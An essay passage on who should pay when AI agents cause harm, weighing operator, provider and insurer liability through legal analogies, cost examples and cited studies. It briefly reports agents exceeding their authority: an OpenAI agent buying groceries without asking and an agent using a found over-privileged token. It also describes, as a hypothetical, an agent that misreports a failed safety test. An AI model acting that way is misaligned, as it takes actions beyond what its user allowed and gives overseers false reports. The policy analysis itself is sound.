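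## Who should answer for what an operator could not have prevented?

Trading firms and makers of self-driving cars work under rules specific to their activity. People who run general-purpose agents mostly have no such rules, so some of them will face losses they could not realistically have prevented.

Suppose the homeware shop's owner chose a well-reviewed agent, set a spending limit and gave her assistant time to read every prompt. Because of a fault in the model, the agent then misread a safety certificate, reported to the assistant that the lamps had passed their tests, and ordered the ones that burned the guest. Somebody still has to pay for the guest's injury, even though the owner took these precautions.

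### The case for operators

The case for holding operators responsible is that they choose to delegate, decide what the agent can reach, know what is at stake and keep the benefit. Schneier adds that a company is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries. If it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its writers, lawyers or doctors even where the software did worse work. His argument applies even if the company can't catch every error, since he argues only that using an agent should never be a way to avoid paying for harm.

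*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Promise Theory, a method for analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. A supplier can therefore only offer a service, and the recipient decides whether to rely on it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle. In this account, an agent's owner has "the ultimate responsibility" for it, and the end user has the final responsibility for deciding to use the whole chain of services.

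However, the shop owner's freedom to refuse the agent altogether does not help her recognise the one order she should refuse. Burgess leaves providers responsible for serious bugs, but it is unclear whether misreading a certificate is a bug or the kind of ordinary error that providers warn about. He also notes that people can protect themselves by accepting the same service from several suppliers. The owner could have a second agent check the first, though this would help less if both ran on the same model and misread the certificate in the same way.

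A defender of operator responsibility can reply that legal liability has never required control over each decision, since employers pay for the mistakes of staff they do not watch.

### Is an agent like an employee?

The CMA already compares AI agents to employees in consumer law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains three grounds on which employers can be liable. The first two are negligent hiring, which means choosing someone likely to cause harm, and negligent supervision, which means failing to train or supervise them. Both apply fairly well to agents, since the owner could be at fault for choosing an agent with a record of dangerous mistakes or for never checking its work. The third, vicarious liability, is the only one that makes a blameless employer liable, and the comparison is weaker there.

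When an employee harms someone, the victim can often sue the employee as well as the employer. The employee may also lose their job, which gives them a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no money to pay a victim and no job to lose, so all of the care has to come from the operator and the provider. This makes it more important that one of them pays for the harm, but it doesn't settle which one should.

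Agents also work much faster than people. A new employee who misunderstands the returns policy might mislead a dozen customers before a colleague notices, while an agent could mislead thousands overnight. But the owner can reduce this risk by starting the agent on a small share of enquiries, so its speed is a stronger reason to expect precautions from her than to excuse her.

The comparison between agents and employees is weakest when many agents fail in the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on models from just three companies. A careless employee normally harms one employer's customers, but a defect in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses at once, none of which trained the model or can retrain it.

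A staffing company that supplies thousands of identically trained temporary workers, and can retrain them all overnight, may be a closer comparison. If one of those workers misled a customer, the customer could reasonably expect the shop to pay, and the shop could reasonably expect the staffing company to answer for the training. The employee comparison is therefore a good reason for the shop to compensate the customer, but it doesn't show that the provider owes the shop nothing.

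In a related proposal, *Acting with AI* (2026) would have courts examine how the person and the AI system planned the work between them. In one of its cases, the developer is liable because the arrangement resembles hiring an independent contractor. Where the AI was only a tool, the paper prefers strict or product liability. Courts would need good records of the planning, and the paper accepts that strict liability serves victims better when such evidence is unavailable.

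Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would limit operators' liability instead. They write that because humans cannot perfectly monitor their agents, holding those humans liable may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective". They propose that people run agents through "A-corps", companies with limited liability that can hold money and make contracts. An owner who put $5,000 into an A-corp would normally risk only that sum, although courts could reach her other assets in some cases. This seems fair to an operator with little control, but a guest with $50,000 of medical bills might recover only $5,000. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring each A-corp to carry insurance.

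### The keeper of a dangerous animal

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) compares releasing an AI agent to letting loose a wild animal. The paper is mainly about agents that commit crimes, for example by hiring people who don't know what they are helping with. The Animals Act 1971 makes an animal's keeper strictly liable for some kinds of damage. Krook suggests a similar law that would treat the user as the agent's keeper and make them pay for damage if they knew the agent was of a dangerous kind, such as one without safeguards.

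Krook raises the main objection himself. If an agent has never done anything dangerous and then goes wrong at random, its user could not have known of the danger and so would not be liable. The law would therefore not cover many of the losses that operators cannot prevent.

The Act offers a way around this, because it is stricter about tigers than about dogs. A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if that tiger had always been gentle, while a dog's keeper is generally liable under the Act only if they knew of the trait that made it dangerous. A legislature could similarly list kinds of agent that are dangerous whatever their record, such as those able to break into computers. An agent that orders lamps seems much more like a dog, so it probably wouldn't belong on the list.

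It is also unclear whether the user is the keeper. Under the Act, the keeper is normally whoever owns or possesses the animal. Many providers own the model, run it on their own computers and can alter it at any time, so under Krook's comparison the provider could just as easily be the keeper.

### The case for providers

Haykel (2025) argues in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that developers are often best placed to build effective safeguards into an agent, because they control its design, training data and safety protocols, while users typically lack both the expertise and the control. Haykel relies on the idea from the economics of law that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

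Suppose one user in 5,000 loses $50,000 to an agent's mistake each year, an expected loss of $10 per user. The provider could halve that expected loss with a fix that costs $2 per user. An operator could also halve it, but only by doing $40 worth of checking.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected loss | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Provider's fix | $2 | $5 | $7 |
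| Operator's checking | $40 | $5 | $45 |

The total cost is lowest when the provider makes the fix and the operator doesn't check. If a disclaimer makes operators bear every loss, they still won't check, because checking costs $40 and saves only $5. The provider won't make the fix either, unless buyers notice and pay for it. The disclaimer therefore leaves the $10 loss in place, although a $2 fix would have halved it.

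A defender of disclaimers can reply that informed operators would pay for the fix. It is worth $5 a year to each of them, so the provider could charge $3 more and both would gain. The provider would then make the fix regardless of which party the contract held responsible.

This is correct if buyers can tell the two products apart, but they could hardly do so from experience. The fix cuts the annual chance of a loss from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000, so almost every user would have a trouble-free year with either product. A provider with a million users would see losses fall from about 200 a year to about 100, if customers reported them.

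Independent tests could give buyers information they can't get from their own experience. Trout and colleagues describe how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers set up, rates cars for crashworthiness. Manufacturers redesign their cars to get better ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to changes prompted by the ratings.

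Information may not be enough, though. The shop owner cannot negotiate at all, and most customers with more power do not use it. In Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge, argues that large financial institutions have the bargaining power to demand better terms. They could ask for a warranty of accuracy, cover for some losses and disclosure of known problems, but most do not. Some may have decided that a cheaper product is worth the risk.

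If the provider had to pay for every loss, it would make the fix and could cover its costs by charging each operator $7 more. Each would then pay a small, certain sum instead of bearing a small chance of losing $50,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classic statement of this argument from *Escola*, a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle. Justice Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across the public.

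### Three objections to making providers pay

Even if a provider cannot see how its customers use an agent, it can find out which tools they have connected and charge more for the risky ones. If it charged everyone the same $7, people who only sort photographs would subsidise people who connect the agent to a bank account. The provider could also cover losses only up to a limit, as MetaMask does.

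Operators might also become careless. Suppose the owner could halve the remaining $5 loss by setting a spending limit, which takes a dollar's worth of her time. With both precautions, the total falls to $5.50, the lowest yet. But if the provider pays for everything, she gains nothing by setting the limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the cost will tend to do too little. This counts against both full provider liability and disclaimers. The owner could instead pay the first few hundred dollars of any loss, or receive less compensation if she ignored a free precaution.

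The third objection is that liability could drive out some developers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) worries about large companies, not the small ones that are the usual concern. Under the law of agency, people with special skills must meet a higher standard. A similar rule for AI might set a higher standard for an agent for doctors than for a general-purpose one. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid making specialised agents and leave them to poorer companies that make less reliable products.

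The problem is most serious for open-source developers. Someone who gives a model away cannot charge $7 to cover losses or repair copies that others have downloaded. Under the cheapest-cost test, much of the responsibility should therefore move to whoever turns the model into an agent and sells it. A volunteer who published a model would usually owe much less than a company that can update every customer's agent overnight.

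Haykel suggests a compromise for US law. A court would presume that the developer was liable if the victim showed that the agent had caused the injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had reasonable safeguards. A small developer could meet this test even if it could not afford to pay for every accident, although Haykel acknowledges that clear standards for developing and deploying AI do not yet exist.

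### Dividing responsibility by control

Passi and Singh want providers and the organisations that deploy agents to share the work of oversight. They say providers should let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it, and should explain what each setting does and when to use it. They want deployers to insist on access to logs and independent review before adopting an agent. Deployers should also decide who can halt the agent or revoke its credentials, and give those people enough time and training.

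It seems natural to divide the cost of failure the same way as the work. The provider would pay for losses caused by an uninformative prompt, and the owner for those caused by rushed approval. If both failed, they would share the loss.

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies similar reasoning to coding tools in which one instruction can start a team of sub-agents. If the developer's design stops the user from seeing what the sub-agents do, the user's failure to intervene does not excuse the developer, because that failure was a foreseeable result of the design. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also considers companies that build products on a developer's model. In one of its examples, responsibility shifts from the model's developer towards a company that built a chat interface for the model, removed the memory between turns and released the interface without safeguards.

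Every extra party makes it easier for the others to blame someone else, so dividing responsibility can leave a victim unable to sue anyone successfully. Suppose a court finds the provider 30% responsible for a $100,000 injury and the shop 70%, but the shop is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the provider, which then has to try to recover the shop's share.

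Operators who sue for their own losses can do even worse. Haykel counts four US states and the District of Columbia where people who are even 1% at fault for their own injury recover nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery once the person's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. He warns that developers will often be able to argue that the user was at least half to blame. In Maryland, one of the four states, an operator who approved a payment slightly too quickly might get nothing from a provider whose agent had made a serious mistake.

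Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors might divide fault. They gave 199 Americans descriptions of fictional accidents, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

About 36% of participants put some blame on the AI in at least one accident, making 97 such judgements in total. Without the AI to blame, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of those cases, instead of giving it all to the company. One participant originally assigned 40% of the blame to the company, 15% to its AI, 10% to the victim and 35% to the user. With the AI removed, this person lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

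The 71 include people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which is reasonable. Allowing for that, participants still assigned extra blame to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements. These were short online exercises without lawyers or deliberation, but they suggest that juries will not automatically attribute an agent's fault to its provider.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the guest well but can be harsh, since a company that was 1% at fault might have to pay nearly all the damages. Requiring a minimum share of fault would make the rule fairer. Pennsylvania, for example, applies it only to defendants who are at least 60% responsible.

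### Limits on money and access

Better safeguards would leave fewer losses to dispute, and spending limits are among the simplest. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* logged an OpenAI agent named Operator into his grocery account. It spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. Haykel notes that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases. A $20 limit enforced by the bank would have blocked even this one, whether or not the agent asked for permission.

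That is one incident, and nobody seems to have measured how much money such limits save. A $20 limit would also allow bad purchases under $20. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes controls at several levels, from restricting which tools the agent can see to restricting the recipient and amount of a payment. It notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these controls, and recommends measuring the legitimate actions they block and the trouble they cause users, as well as the attacks they stop.

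More evidence supports narrow permissions, but there is also evidence that people rarely use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. With one common type of GitHub token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. PocketOS had a similar problem with the token its agent found.

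Telling an agent to be careful helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that larger models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool too early half to two-thirds less often when they could see how much power each tool had. But most models mainly tried the ordinary tools first and then used the powerful ones anyway, so the paper concludes that systems still have to enforce the limits.

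Software could also choose the permissions. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people still grant agents too much access, though they become less willing to grant it after an agent makes a mistake. The high-confidence predictions of the paper's model matched users' choices 94.4% of the time. Using such a model would spare people many permission decisions, but it would also reproduce their tendency to grant too much access.

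### Actions that people can undo

An operator who misses a mistake can still avoid the loss if somebody can reverse the mistake. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, divides actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. The shop could compensate for a bad order by returning the lamps and paying the postage, but it could not undo the guest's burn.

People often cannot tell in advance whether an action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools that agents use. Their draft ratings differed from the tools' own labels for about a quarter of the tools they could compare. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether somebody had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. They do not claim that all their ratings are accurate or that using them reduces harm.

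Research on undoing agents' actions is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found some way to reverse mistakes in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing a payment or a deletion were even rarer. To undo a mistake, operators also have to know that it happened. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder successfully but silently overwrites files its user wanted to keep.

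PocketOS is still the best practical evidence. It got its data back because Railway kept separate backups. Railway now also delays deletions by 48 hours, which, like the backups, doesn't depend on the judgement of the agent or its supervisor, but someone has to notice the mistake in that time.

### Logs and insurance

Logs can help establish who should pay for an accident and help prevent another, but they do not prevent the first one. Trout and colleagues write that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model made a mistake or the customer set it up badly. Kevin Williams, who runs an AI consultancy, predicts in Barry's article that the organisations that survive the first major court verdict will be those that can prove a person reviewed the AI's output. A log of that review might protect the operator in court without protecting anyone else, because the reviewer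 can still miss the danger.

Records are more useful when many are studied together. Starting in the 1980s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to learn what was going wrong in operations. Trout and colleagues report that the insurers and the society used the results to develop safer practices, and that doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment presumably helped too, but Trout and colleagues say experts widely regard the claims project as a major cause of the decline.

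Insurance against cyberattacks has a weaker record. Insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, and colleagues blame insurers for keeping data to themselves and failing to agree on minimum security controls. They think AI insurance could avoid these mistakes, though the change they cite in anaesthesia took decades.

How insurers set premiums also matters. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) models an insurer that charges every customer of an agent product the same premium. Customers with low-risk uses, such as processing documents, subsidise those who use agents for financial operations, and then leave. The paper proposes tying cover to controls that an insurer can audit, and using human oversight only where it reduces losses, instead of keeping it as "a default liability shield". The shop owner might then pay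 a lower premium if she used a list of approved suppliers.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, with limits up to $50 million, but these are expensive and often narrow. Most businesses with any cover have it by accident, under older policies that do not mention AI agents, and insurers are starting to exclude the risk from those policies.

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers also exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, such as hallucinations or outages, because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. But operators can do least about these losses, and providers' terms generally exclude them too. Khater expects insurers to demand that providers share the risk before covering a business. If he is wrong, the shop owner could follow all of this advice, buy insurance and still have to pay for the misread certificate herself.
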